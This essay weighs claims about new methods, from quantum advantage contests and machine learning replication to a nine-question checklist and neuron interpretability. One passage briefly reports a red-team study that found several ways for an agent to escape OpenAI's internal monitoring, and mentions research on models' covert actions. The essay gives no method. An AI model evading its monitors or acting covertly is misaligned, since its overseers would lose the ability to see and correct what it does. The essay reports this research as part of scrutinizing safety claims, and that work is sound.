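A few weeks before Tang posted her proof, Aaronson was at a quantum computing programme in Berkeley and invited her there to explain it. Her audience included Kerenidis and Prakash, who knew the problem better than anyone and had the most reason to look for a mistake. Aaronson recalls that after four hours of lectures and questions, the experts agreed that the result looked solid. He advised her to put it online only after that session.

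Examiners can sometimes check a proof in four hours because they have everything they need in front of them. They don't have to obtain data, rent computers or trust the speaker.

But they could judge only the reasoning. The running time in the version Aaronson described had exponents of 33 and 24, but he guessed that the algorithm would run much faster in practice. He invited readers of his blog to try it, and one programmed the tree storage, then got distracted and stopped. Nobody knew how the method performed on real data until Arrazola and colleagues ran it in 2019.

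Kerenidis and Prakash's paper would probably have passed the same examination in 2016, since their algorithm did what they said. Experts who check a proof line by line have no particular reason to devise a competing classical algorithm that the proof doesn't mention. Tang found one because she spent a year working on whether one existed.

### D-Wave's magnets

D-Wave's claim was about a spin glass, a network of tiny magnets that can each point up or down. Random couplings give some pairs lower energy when they line up and others lower energy when they point in opposite directions, and usually no arrangement gives every pair its lower energy. D-Wave's machine, a quantum annealer, starts with every magnet in a superposition of up and down, then strengthens the couplings over 7 to 40 billionths of a second. Repeated measurements show how strongly the magnets in each pair are correlated. A direct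 classical simulation of N magnets has to track 2ᴺ amplitudes.

In March 2024, *Computational supremacy in quantum simulation* concluded that no known approach could match the annealer's accuracy in a reasonable time. *Science* published the paper a year later as *Beyond-classical computation in quantum simulation*. Scientific American's *Controversial 'Quantum Advantage' Claim Made by Computing Firm D-Wave* said that the largest conventional supercomputers would need hundreds of thousands of years.

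D-Wave's team had tried several competing classical methods, including tensor networks. A tensor network stores a small table of numbers for each magnet and links it to other tables. Larger links can hold more entanglement but require more computation. The team's most reliable version arranged the tables in a line, which suits a chain of magnets. In a three-dimensional lattice, many neighbours end up far apart on the line, so the links have to grow exponentially with the size of the lattice.

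The early draft gave other researchers a year to look for a better method (Science News, *A quantum computing milestone is immediately challenged by a supercomputer*). In *Dynamics of disordered quantum systems with two- and three-dimensional tensor networks*, Tindall, Mello and colleagues (2025) arranged the tables in the shape of the lattice and updated them with belief propagation, a 40-year-old algorithm in which neighbouring tables exchange summaries until the summaries stop changing. The algorithm is fast, but short loops in the network make it inaccurate, so the team corrected for the loops, but only at the end, when they measured the correlations. D-Wave's team had also tried lattice-shaped networks, but with smaller links and larger errors.

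Both sides measured error as the overall size of the differences between the estimated and true correlations for all pairs, divided by the overall size of the true correlations. Tindall and colleagues got lower errors than the annealer on a two-dimensional cylinder and a three-dimensional diamond lattice, and about the same error on a cubic lattice. For a fixed annealing time, their computing time grew only in proportion to the number of magnets.

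King, Nocera and colleagues (2025), from D-Wave and its partners, replied five weeks later with a list of what the challengers had left out:

- the "biclique" networks, in which each magnet in one group interacts with every magnet in another;
- three-dimensional lattices of more than 54 qubits, when D-Wave had gone up to 567;
- couplings restricted to 1 and −1, which make correlations spread faster;
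- the longest annealing times;
- correlations among four magnets at once.

They added that they had deliberately not claimed two-dimensional lattices were out of classical reach.

King and colleagues argued, among other things, that the calculation would take too long. Tindall and colleagues' method took 15.5 seconds of processor time for each pair in a 50-qubit example. A network of 567 magnets has about 4.3 billion groups of four, so at 15.5 seconds per group, a set of 300 networks would take over 600,000 years on one processor. King and colleagues concede that there may be faster ways to estimate the quantity, such as sampling. This is a large concession, because the 600,000-year figure is for one naive calculation and doesn't establish how hard the problem is.

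Classical researchers have since worked through much of the list. A later version of Tindall and colleagues' paper covers diamond lattices with hundreds of qubits. *Truncated Wigner dynamics of biclique quantum spin glasses* (2026) applied an approximation that takes little compute to the bicliques. The approximation reproduced how an overall measure of magnetic order varies from one network to another and how a four-magnet statistic scales. In *Numerical simulation of D-Wave's quantum advantage experiment with time-dependent variational Monte Carlo* (2026), Wiersema, a coauthor of D-Wave's original paper, came close to the annealer's accuracy on all four kinds of network tested, for annealing times of 7 and 20 nanoseconds. Wiersema also simulated a 72-qubit biclique and closely matched the machine's results, but the method had trouble with larger cubic lattices.

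D-Wave still denies that anyone has overturned its result, and in 2026 it called that claim "inaccurate and not supported by the scientific record". Its objection has some merit for the largest lattices and the longest times. After the first challenge, its team ran a cubic lattice of 3,367 qubits. Wiersema says the restricted couplings are also difficult for the tensor networks. *Evaluating classical simulations with a quantum processor* (2025) compares the two approaches on such couplings.

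Neither side can check its correlations directly at the sizes still in dispute, because the reliable line method works only for small networks. King and colleagues instead checked a single number that describes how order spreads across the whole lattice. They measured 2.80 ± 0.32, and the accepted value is 2.85. The agreement is reassuring, but the margin is wide enough that a machine with many wrong correlations could also fall within it. The broad claim about classical methods has not held up, and the narrower one that remains is the hardest to verify.

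### A public contest

IBM had itself challenged an earlier claim. In 2019 Google reported that its 53-qubit processor had taken 200 seconds to produce random samples that would take a classical computer 10,000 years. IBM soon estimated that a classical computer could do it in two and a half days. Classical programs eventually produced better samples in less time than the quantum processor. Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* that the 10,000-year estimate was for one particular algorithm and was never a lower bound.

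In November 2025, IBM and three partners opened the Quantum Advantage Tracker, a public website for disputes over claims of quantum advantage. The tracker's *Benchmarking quantum advantage* describes quantum advantage as a falsifiable hypothesis. Researchers post their circuits and results, anyone can respond with a classical solution, and independent reviewers discuss the entries in public.

One of the first contests involved "peaked" circuits, which produce one string of bits much more often than any other. The designer knows the string in advance, so answers are easy to check. In October 2025 the company BlueQubit reported that a quantum computer had found the string in about two hours, and extrapolated that its classical method would need 3.2 million years. IBM's *Quantum Advantage Tracker* recounts that by February, new classical methods could solve BlueQubit's problems in anywhere from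 seconds to an hour. Its *Advantage trackers* page lists a classical time of 38 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU) for a circuit with about 4,000 gates. IBM's own researchers submitted that result, which beat IBM's quantum hardware.

On July 30, 2026, IBM and its partners announced three demonstrations of quantum advantage. The main one, with the University of Chicago, addressed how to show that a quantum computer got the right answer when no classical computer can calculate it, a problem Google's experiment had left open. In *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, Martiel, Javadi-Abhari and colleagues (2026) started with a circuit of Clifford gates, which a classical computer can simulate efficiently. They used extra qubits to check for errors and kept only the runs that passed every check. They then added non-Clifford gates called T gates, which usually make a circuit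 hard to simulate, but only where these wouldn't disturb the checks. The team could therefore measure the quality of the easy circuit and use it to bound the quality of the hard one.

The first version used a chain of 70 qubits, 70 layers of two-qubit gates and 468 T gates. The machine ran the circuit about 3.5 million times to get 2,051 accepted samples in 16 minutes. Their guaranteed fidelity, or overlap with the ideal state, was 0.284, where 1 is a perfect match. IBM (2026) said that leading classical methods would take "infeasible amounts of time".

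### Sideways through the circuit

The claim for the chain stood for a few weeks. An ordinary simulation moves forward in time and tracks all 70 qubits at once, which takes 2⁷⁰ numbers, or about 10²¹. Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026), in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, moved along the chain instead, taking each qubit through all its time steps before going on to the next. Neighbouring qubits interact only in every other layer, so 35 gates connect one qubit to the next, and each of these gates needs only a two-valued link. The simulation therefore holds 2³⁵ numbers, or about 34 billion, which fit on eight GPUs. T gates act on one qubit at a time and add no links, so the number of T gates doesn't affect the memory needed.

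Manabe and colleagues used 256 GPUs to calculate the probabilities of all 2,051 published outputs in 37 minutes. Producing samples is a different task, and they projected that samples of comparable quality would take about 11 minutes on the same machines.

IBM's team had used a general-purpose search program to look for an efficient order for this kind of calculation. The program found one whose largest table had 2⁴³ entries, 256 times as many as Manabe and colleagues needed. As with the untuned AdamW baselines, the team used the right kind of rival method but not the best version of it.

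IBM's team then joined the ends of the chain to form a ring, which has no end to start from. Manabe and colleagues judged their method impractical for the new circuit, which had 64 qubits and 314 T gates. Qiu and colleagues sampled it in early November, about eight weeks after it appeared on the tracker. This took 864 seconds on eight GPUs, compared with 870 seconds on the quantum processor.

They also guaranteed a minimum fidelity for their samples. They picked the first 44 bits of each sample at random and computed the distribution of the other 20. To measure the error this introduced, they chose 64 samples before the run and recalculated them more precisely. This gave a fidelity of at least 0.908 with 95 percent confidence, while the quantum processor's guarantee for the ring was 0.349. With only 64 samples checked, even a perfect sampler's guarantee couldn't have been higher than 0.911.

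The ring was easier to simulate classically than it looked because of the error checks. A T gate has to go where it won't affect the checks, and such places are rare early in the circuit. Only one of the 314 T gates was in the first 50 of the 73 layers, and late T gates add little to the classical computation required. Qiu and colleagues stress that this isn't a general law, and they give examples of circuits that can be verified without becoming easier to simulate.

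Within a week, IBM's team released a revised ring that has 35 T gates in its first half. Qiu and colleagues can't simulate this ring with their methods, but its guaranteed fidelity is only 0.162.

| Tracker entry | Quantum time | Best classical answer | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaked circuit, about 4,000 gates | 633 s, plus 197 s of classical processing | 38 s on one GPU | Matched |
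| 70-qubit chain, no T gates | 1,950 s | 1,265 s on eight GPUs | Matched |
| 70-qubit chain, 468 T gates | 966 s | 2,238 s on 256 GPUs | Probabilities calculated, sampling time projected |
| 64-qubit ring, 314 T gates | 870 s | 864 s on eight GPUs | Matched |
| 64-qubit ring, revised | – | – | No known match |
| Qedma's magnet simulation, up to 74 qubits | – | – | No known match |
| Algorithmiq's echo experiment, 56 qubits | – | – | No known match |

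IBM's team had estimated that the circuit in the second row would take up to 10²⁵ seconds by classical methods, or about 300 million billion years.

The last two rows are the other claims from July 30. The company Qedma simulated oscillating magnets. PostQuantum's *IBM Declares a "Quantum Advantage Era." The Three Papers Make Different Claims* (2026) reports that two classical calculations on 12,888 nodes of the Fugaku supercomputer began to disagree with each other at 51 qubits. A different type of quantum computer reproduced the oscillation at selected points, so the oscillation is unlikely to be a quirk of IBM's hardware.

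Algorithmiq measured how a disturbance spreads through a disordered material. Its answers agreed to within 0.03 under five different noise conditions, but it has no bound on their error. Algorithmiq says no classical method reliably covered the whole range of the problem during its eight months on the tracker.

How much an entry's survival on the tracker tells us depends on the attacks it has faced. A claim that nobody challenges can stand for years. At least three groups using classical methods challenged the circuits with T gates, partly because the posted circuits and samples gave them an exact target. Claims are also contested outside the tracker. In *Fast classical simulation of 'Fast, accurate, high-resolution simulation…'* (August 2026), Ouyang, Chi and Chan recalculated 7,260 measured quantities from another quantum experiment, faster and more accurately than the hardware had.

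### Replication in machine learning

Machine learning has no tracker of this kind for most of its claims, and few researchers systematically repeat one another's work. In the best-known attempt, Edward Raff tried to replicate 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without using the authors' code. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) reports that he succeeded with 63.5 percent of them.

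Help from authors seemed to matter a great deal. Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers, and replicated 22 of the 26 that drew a reply but only one of the other 24. The replies may not have caused the difference, because authors with sound papers may be more willing to answer. One person also chose all the papers, and some of the failures could be due to Raff's own mistakes.

AI agents can now do some of this work. *PaperBench* (Starace and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine learning papers, again without the authors' code. The test divides the papers into 8,316 small requirements, and a language model grades the results. The best agent scored 21 percent. On three of the papers, doctoral researchers scored 41 percent after 48 hours of work, and the best AI model on those three scored 27 percent. These scores are from early 2025 and are a poor guide to agents at the end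 of 2026, which are far more capable.

Some benchmarks reward agents for matching a paper's results, but even a perfect score wouldn't show that the paper's claim is fair. Anyone who faithfully repeats a comparison with an untuned AdamW baseline will get the same inflated speedup. To find the error, they would have to look for a stronger baseline, and these benchmarks don't measure the ability to do that.

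### Hiring agents to look for a rival

Agents can probably search for rival methods. Claude Code wrote most of a leading neural network verifier, and OpenAI's unreleased model attempted far more mathematics problems than any research group could take on. Both tasks suit AI because a computer or an expert can check the answers, and the same is true of many baselines. An agent can try hundreds of learning rates for AdamW, or many calculation orders for a quantum circuit, and keep whichever works best.

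For large language models, though, the main expense is the training run each setting needs, and an agent doesn't make that run any cheaper. A wide search on a noisy test will also turn up some rivals that win by luck, so the final comparison needs fresh data.

Choosing the task is harder to delegate. An agent told to speed up the classical programs in Kerenidis and Prakash's comparison would have worked on the wrong problem. Someone first had to notice that a classical program needed to return only one product to be a fair comparison.

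A search that finds no strong rival is useful only if we know how often such searches find one when it exists. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a strong rival exists, and an agent finds 80 percent of the rivals that exist. If the agent finds nothing, the chance that a rival exists falls to 0.1/0.6, or about 17 percent. If the agent finds only 30 percent of existing rivals, the chance falls to 0.35/0.85, or about 41 percent.

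Researchers could estimate this success rate by giving agents old claims whose rivals are already known. Tang's algorithm would be a poor test, since any current model has probably read about it. The quantum tracker has better test cases, because several of its entries were overturned in the second half of 2026, after the training data of some models ends. With a few dozen such cases, researchers could judge how strongly an unsuccessful search suggests that no rival exists.

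### Tests that need the developer's permission

Manabe and colleagues, from Singapore and NVIDIA, needed nothing from IBM except the files it had posted. Safety researchers often lack equivalent access. An outsider can send prompts to a closed model, but usually can't train a probe on its activations, compare versions from before and after safety training, or read its full reasoning. Schoen and colleagues' results on covert actions depended on reading the models' full reasoning and on training two OpenAI models, so an independent team couldn't repeat the experiment without OpenAI's help.

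Publishing a model's weights does not let outsiders check what it was trained on. Anyone can download Qwen2.5-Math, but not its training data, so outsiders could only infer that the data included the test problems. The developer could have confirmed this or ruled it out by searching the data.

Incentives make this worse. A failed replication takes as much work as a successful one and usually does less for a career than a new method. Some teams publish negative results anyway, as a DeepMind team did with sparse autoencoders before changing its priorities. AI companies also have a commercial interest in claims about their own models. D-Wave and IBM had a similar interest, but their rivals could run the calculations themselves, and IBM's own researchers beat the company's hardware.

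Two AI companies recently gave outsiders more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared the six to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited publication rights.

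OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

This sort of access works well for checking claims about what a company does. Before the November agreements, researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to watch its internal agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) reports several ways for an agent to escape monitoring. It also reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began, which no one could have discovered by sending prompts to a public model.

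Embedded evaluators could also test claims about a finished model's behaviour, if they are allowed to examine its reasoning and earlier versions. Claims that one training method is safer than another are harder to test, because a fair comparison means training the model both ways with equal tuning. Evaluators would still need the company to pay for those runs. Without them, evaluators can at least check the company's records to see how many settings the company tried for each method.

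Readers of the resulting reports have to take more on trust than visitors to the quantum tracker. Anyone with enough GPUs can repeat Qiu and colleagues' calculation, but only people with the same access as METR can repeat its work at Anthropic. Redactions can also make a claim harder to check. For example, the size of a training run may be a trade secret, but readers may need it to judge whether the comparison with the baseline was fair.

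## A checklist for judging a new method, with three trials

Anyone can ask how the comparison behind a claim was made, though few readers have eight GPUs to repeat a quantum simulation and hardly anyone has METR's access to Anthropic. Each of these nine questions comes with an episode that shows why it matters, an easy test, and an answer that should lower confidence in the claim.

1. What resource does the method save? Muon needs less data than AdamW, but in one comparison with equal training time AdamW did better on language models. Restate the claim in whatever the user is short of, such as hours, dollars or gigabytes. Doubt it if the gain disappears.
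2. What does the method get for free, and did the baseline get it too? Kerenidis and Prakash stored the ratings in trees and asked for one product, while their classical rivals had to fill in the whole table. Give the baseline the same storage and the same task, and think for an hour about what it could do. Doubt the claim if the baseline had less help or more work.
3. Did anyone tune the strongest rival as carefully as the new method? Raising the learning rate made AdamW nearly twice as fast at training a small model, which is as much as several new optimizers had promised. Count the settings that the researchers tried on each side, then vary the baseline's most important one. An old recipe for the baseline is a bad sign.
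4. Is there a lower bound, or has nobody found a rival? The fast Fourier transform went unbeaten from the 1960s until 2026. Look for the theorem and check which methods it covers. If there isn't one, find out who has looked for a rival on exactly this task. Confidence should fall if few people have.
5. Does a random or ablated version do as well? Random rewards gave Qwen2.5-Math most of the improvement that correct ones did. Replace the part that supposedly does the work with noise and see whether the score drops. If it barely moves, the explanation is probably wrong.
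6. Is the output usable? HHL leaves its solution in a quantum state, and reading one entry takes about n runs. Write down what the user will do next and work out what that costs. It may cost more than the method saved.
7. What is the full cost, constants included? Tang's first bound came to 10²⁴ steps for a modest example. Put the numbers from a real problem into the formula. Doubt the practical claim if the new method wins only on problems larger than any that people have.
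8. Does the gain hold with scale and on other models? The best new optimizers' speedup fell from 1.4× to 1.1× as models grew. Try two more sizes and one more family of models. A shrinking gain, or a gain on one model only, is a reason for doubt.
9. Who has replicated it, and with what access? Outsiders answered IBM's first circuit within weeks because IBM had posted the circuit and its samples. Search for a test by a team with its own code, and check whether that team also looked for a better baseline. Be less confident if only the developer could run the test.

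Adding the answers up into a score would be a mistake, because one unfair baseline can account for an entire speedup, even if the claim does well on every other question. A question nobody has answered yet should also count less against the claim than a bad answer.

### Other people's lists

Machine learning already has checklists, but most of them are for authors. The NeurIPS conference asks authors about limitations, assumptions, training settings, error bars and computing resources, among other things. REFORMS, written for scientists who use machine learning in their own fields, emphasizes mistakes such as leakage, where information about the test answers gets into the training data. Both lists help because a reader can't judge a comparison without knowing how it was done. But an author could truthfully report every setting and still make an unfair comparison, such as one between a tuned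 optimizer and AdamW on its GPT-3 recipe.

*The vast world of quantum advantage* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) proposes five properties of an ideal quantum advantage. There should be strong evidence for it in advance (predictability), and it should apply to many naturally occurring problems (typicality). It should also survive noise, allow efficient checking and have practical value. The paper's first example of how hard it is to predict an advantage is the quantum recommendation algorithm.

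Huang and colleagues' ranking of evidence also shows that the question about lower bounds has answers between yes and no. They put formal proof first, followed by a proof that the advantage follows from some widely believed conjecture, which is what HHL has. A third kind of evidence combines proofs with calculations for particular problems. It can show that a quantum algorithm would beat the best known classical one before anyone builds the hardware, but it can't rule out that someone will later find a better classical algorithm.

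In *Quantum Computer Benchmarking*, Rohe, Harjes Ruiloba and colleagues (2025) reviewed tests of quantum computers and drew out six principles that such tests should meet, including fairness, reproducibility and scalability. A company can pass a fair test and still draw too broad a conclusion from it, so these principles complement a checklist for judging a new method.

### Kerenidis and Prakash in 2017

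A reader who applied the nine questions to the quantum recommendation algorithm a year before Tang's result would have found several of the answers reassuring. The algorithm saved time, which matters to a platform with millions of visitors. Its output was one product, ready to show to a customer, and anyone could check the proofs.

Other answers would have been incomplete. The total resources required depended on a QRAM that nobody had built. The speedup was supposed to grow with the size of the platform, but only if the ratings table had low rank, which Kerenidis and Prakash assumed rather than measured. Nobody could run the algorithm at a useful size, so other researchers could check only the mathematics.

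The bad answers were all about the classical side. The rival programs had ordinary storage and a harder task, so tuning them would not have made the comparison fair. There was no lower bound for classical algorithms. No one had tried the theoretical version of an ablation either, replacing phase estimation with ordinary sampling to see whether the algorithm still worked.

A careful reader would therefore have accepted that the algorithm was exponentially faster than known classical methods and left open whether it was faster than all possible ones. That was the right conclusion in 2017, and the survey of early quantum computers reached roughly the same one in January 2018 without using a checklist.

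But asking these questions could not have produced Tang's algorithm. Aaronson had already asked the right one in 2015, when he wrote that the most important uncertainty about HHL-like algorithms was whether classical sampling could do about as well once someone had accounted for all the conditions. He still expected no such classical algorithm for recommendations, and Tang needed most of a year to find one.

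The missing lower bound wasn't enough to predict the outcome either, because Shor's factoring algorithm lacks one too. When Huang and colleagues wrote in 2025, decades of research had produced no efficient classical way to factor, despite huge financial incentives to find one. Hardly anyone had looked for a classical rival to the recommendation algorithm, so the missing lower bound should have worried readers much more there than in factoring.

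### Zhao and colleagues in 2026

For their theorem on quantum memory, Zhao and colleagues have a much better answer to the question on which the recommendation claim failed. They prove a lower bound that doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture and that applies to a classical machine given the same samples as the quantum one.

The proven bound is on memory, though, and it extends to time only for data that keeps changing. For fixed data, the best known classical algorithm with equally little memory is much slower, but they haven't proved that no fast one exists. They argue that finding one would probably require progress on long-standing problems in complexity theory.

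The quantum computer receives a suitable stream of data that it doesn't have to prepare. *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (Markidis, 2026) lists what preparing it involves. Someone has to decide what each position in the quantum state stands for, which may mean sorting the data into bins or categories first. Someone also has to draw the samples, and that work counts towards the total resources used.

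The samples must arrive while the quantum computation is running. Suppose there are a million positions and the permitted error for one query is 1 percent. Ignoring constant factors, the method needs about 100 million samples per query, each of which triggers a small rotation. At a million samples per second, a single query takes 100 seconds. The quantum state has to survive that long, or error correction has to protect it.

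A rotation can itself take many elementary gates, because it has to single out one position, and each position is a pattern across all the qubits (20 in this example). The control system also has to let each new sample change a computation already under way. Markidis contrasts this with the usual way of using a quantum computer, which is to submit a finished circuit as a job and wait for the results.

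Markidis avoided the timing problem by moving the sampling to an ordinary computer, which draws the samples first, adds up the rotations for each position and compiles them into one fixed circuit. Markidis tested this method by using it to find related DNA sequences from the short strings they contain. For strings of length two, the sequence ACGAC contains AC twice and CG and GA once each, so the two rotations for AC can merge into one. The results converged with relatively few samples, but the circuits were still too deep for current quantum computers.

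This experiment is both a partial replication and an ablation. It supports the recipe for building the quantum operation, but Markidis points out that the proved memory advantage doesn't carry over, because the ordinary computer now has to store a summary of the samples and a description of the circuit. The quantum operation is the same in both versions, so the advantage must come from using each sample as it arrives and then discarding it.

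Some evidence suggests that the technique works more widely. Zhao and colleagues simulated the sampling step on random functions, vectors and matrices of many sizes, and the number of samples it needed closely matched their predictions. *Four Ways to Stream* (2026) also builds up small rotations, but under different rules. Each position appears a fixed number of times in random order, and requests for an answer arrive mid-stream, so the computer must always have a quantum state ready.

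The practical comparison is weaker than the theorem, because the classical rivals were general-purpose programs and nobody has run the quantum side.

The claim can be judged by the five properties of Huang and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the memory result. It is about as predictable as a claim can be, but its typicality and usefulness are much less certain. I expect the theorem to stand and the list of suitable datasets to be short.

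### One job per neuron

The claim about neurons is an estimate from experiments, so almost every question on the checklist applies to it. A neuron in a language model multiplies its activation by a fixed vector and adds the result to a running state that passes from layer to layer. In many recent models the activation can be positive or negative, and researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles.

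Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) estimated that about 90 percent of neuron poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7 percent of neurons in an older model were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

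The new figure comes from preliminary audits of what activates each pole, and it depends on how weak an activation must be before the auditor ignores it. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so an auditor could count one job or three. Tools can also mislead. One that used only the preceding text attributed some unrelated jobs to the Titanic neuron, when the neuron was often just detecting that the next word would be "boat". Cammarata treats the percentage as a rough guide and warns against reading much into it.

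A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in these experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. The team then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

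Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used that description to predict when the neuron would fire. The second model distinguished activating passages from random text with 95 percent accuracy.

Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons output as well as what makes them fire. Shone and Dunlap interpreted each neuron's output vector, then tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to seemingly unrelated inputs, about the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but helps the model produce "John" both times. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

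Shone and Dunlap's result makes Cammarata's picture more plausible, but it doesn't test his 90 percent figure, because the two studies counted different things. If every neuron in a model had two unrelated jobs but never did both at once, Shone and Dunlap's measure would be 0 percent, its best possible result, even though the share of neurons with one job would also be 0 percent, the worst possible.

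The method would save the work of training a sparse autoencoder or collecting labels, since the neurons are already there, but the agents that write the descriptions need computing time. A fair comparison would be with a sparse autoencoder whose features get equally good descriptions from the same agents. Comparing 90 percent with the 1.7 percent from 2023 mixes the effects of better tools, newer models and a different way of scoring.

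Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with autoencoder features more directly and found that circuits built from neurons are as sparse as circuits built from those features. This removes one reason to prefer autoencoders, but a short list of neurons is useful only if people can understand those neurons.

The evidence here is an argument about what training should produce, not a lower bound. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to pack extra concepts into the running state but not into the neurons, because packing them everywhere would cause too much interference and correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worth the effort. This is a reason to find the claim plausible, but it gives no way to tell 90 percent from 60.

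Random controls matter because untrained networks once produced convincing autoencoder features. Tigges and colleagues rightly included random directions among their baselines. But the 95 percent accuracy is easier to achieve than it sounds, because random text is rarely about the same subject. If a neuron fired only for the sinking of the Titanic, the description "Titanic" would pass this test while being wrong about every passage on the ship's construction. Passages on closely related subjects would make a harder test.

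*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) notes that expert neurons look unusually selective when measured only on the tokens the router sends them. As another control, the team sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering program in two mixture-of-experts models. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity in those models came from the sorting. The team had not yet tried this on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the router depends less on what the token is.

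The same team tested how the sparsity result changes with scale, using 23 open models. For each model, they counted how many neurons had to be kept per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

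At one second per description, a person would need 79 hours to read the descriptions of the 286,000 neurons for a single token. Agents read faster, and a description can be reused, but a complete explanation of a long answer would still be enormous. For the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, inneratom-ai also counted an always-active shared expert that the original test had left alone. The share of neurons kept then rose from about 8 percent to about 18 percent under the original rule, or to 12 percent with a better way of ranking the neurons.

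People can already use the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models. These tasks are fairer tests of usefulness than the percentage of clean neurons.

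Anyone can replicate the audits because the models are open. By late November 2026, inneratom-ai was planning a labelling study to test the 90 percent estimate directly. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether the techniques work on the unpublished designs of closed models, though some of the work probably transfers.

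Several teams using different methods now support the broad claim that neurons are far more readable than researchers believed in 2023. The 90 percent figure is much less certain, because a different definition of "one job" could change it a lot even if nobody made a mistake.

### Two ways to be wrong

If Cammarata is right, interpretability researchers spent years avoiding a good method. They turned to autoencoders partly because early image models seemed too tangled to interpret. In the last layer of InceptionV1, one such model, almost no neurons made sense. Cammarata reports that ordinary design improvements make 99 to 100 percent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret, without changing the model's size or training data. In one famous circuit, a car feature seemed to be hidden among dog neurons. This was the only such example that Cammarata and Chris Olah published, and the only one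 Cammarata ever saw. The nine questions would have been just as useful for testing the pessimistic claim, which rested on a few models and weak tools.

A checklist full of reasons for doubt can encourage this sort of mistake. Any new method has flaws, and its inventors have usually had less time to improve it than users of the old method have had to improve theirs. More fundamentally, Huang and colleagues proved that some quantum advantages can't be predicted with classical resources alone, so anyone who insists on strong evidence in advance will reject some real advantages.

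Trusting a bad method can be worse, and how much worse depends on its use. Let p be the probability that a method works, G the cost of rejecting it if it does, and B the cost of relying on it if it doesn't. Relying on it is the better choice when

p > B/(B + G).

Suppose a company wants to release a model because a deception detector found nothing. If a false assurance would be 99 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the company should be more than 99 percent sure that the detector works. If the company instead uses the detector only to decide which transcripts its staff read first, and they still read a random sample as before, a bad detector wastes some of their time. If that is a quarter as bad as missing out on a good detector, 20 percent confidence is enough.

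The same evidence can therefore justify using neurons to look for problems in a model but be far too weak to justify declaring the model safe. The danger is that people will start using a method for the second purpose without new tests. Staff who find the detector helpful may stop reading the random sample, which raises B even though nobody decided to take that risk.

Rejecting a method is also easier to reverse if someone keeps working on it. A laboratory that doubts a new optimizer can try it on a small model for little money, and a funder can support one team that disagrees with everyone else. The decision to rely on a bad safety method may not be reversible.

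### The claims that didn't shrink

Most of the episodes behind these questions are famous because a claim shrank under scrutiny. This is a serious weakness, because a warning sign is useful only if it is more common among bad claims than good ones.

Suppose that half of all new claims hold up, and that 90 percent of the rest lack a lower bound. If 30 percent of the good claims also lack one, then a claim without a lower bound has a 75 percent chance of failing. If 90 percent of the good claims lack one, the chance is 50 percent, the same as for any new claim. A collection of failed claims can show how often failures lack a lower bound, but not how often good claims do.

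The quantum tracker offers a small test of the checklist, because people post claims there before anyone knows how they will turn out. By late November 2026, classical methods had matched or nearly matched four of the seven entries described earlier, and the other three had no known match. Nobody had proved a classical lower bound for any of the seven, so asking for one couldn't have separated the two groups. The number of people who had tried to beat each entry would have been more informative.

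Muon is a different sort of counterexample. Some early comparisons used a poorly tuned AdamW baseline, and a reader who noticed would have been right to expect less than a twofold speedup but wrong to expect none. Poor baseline tuning is better evidence that a gain is exaggerated than that it doesn't exist.

Some of the questions don't depend on the history. Even if every past claim had turned out well, a speed comparison wouldn't show that a method is faster if its rival was doing a harder task, and a score wouldn't show that a method works if random noise could match it. The chosen episodes can't show how often these problems occur or how much a typical claim will shrink.

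To test the checklist, researchers could answer the nine questions for every new optimizer or interpretability method published in one month, before anyone tries to replicate it, and record how much of each gain they expect to survive. After two years they could compare their forecasts with the results, including those for papers that got no attention. The estimate for neurons could be an early case. If an independent team fixes its definition of "one job" in advance and still gets about 90 percent, the doubts about thresholds were too strong.
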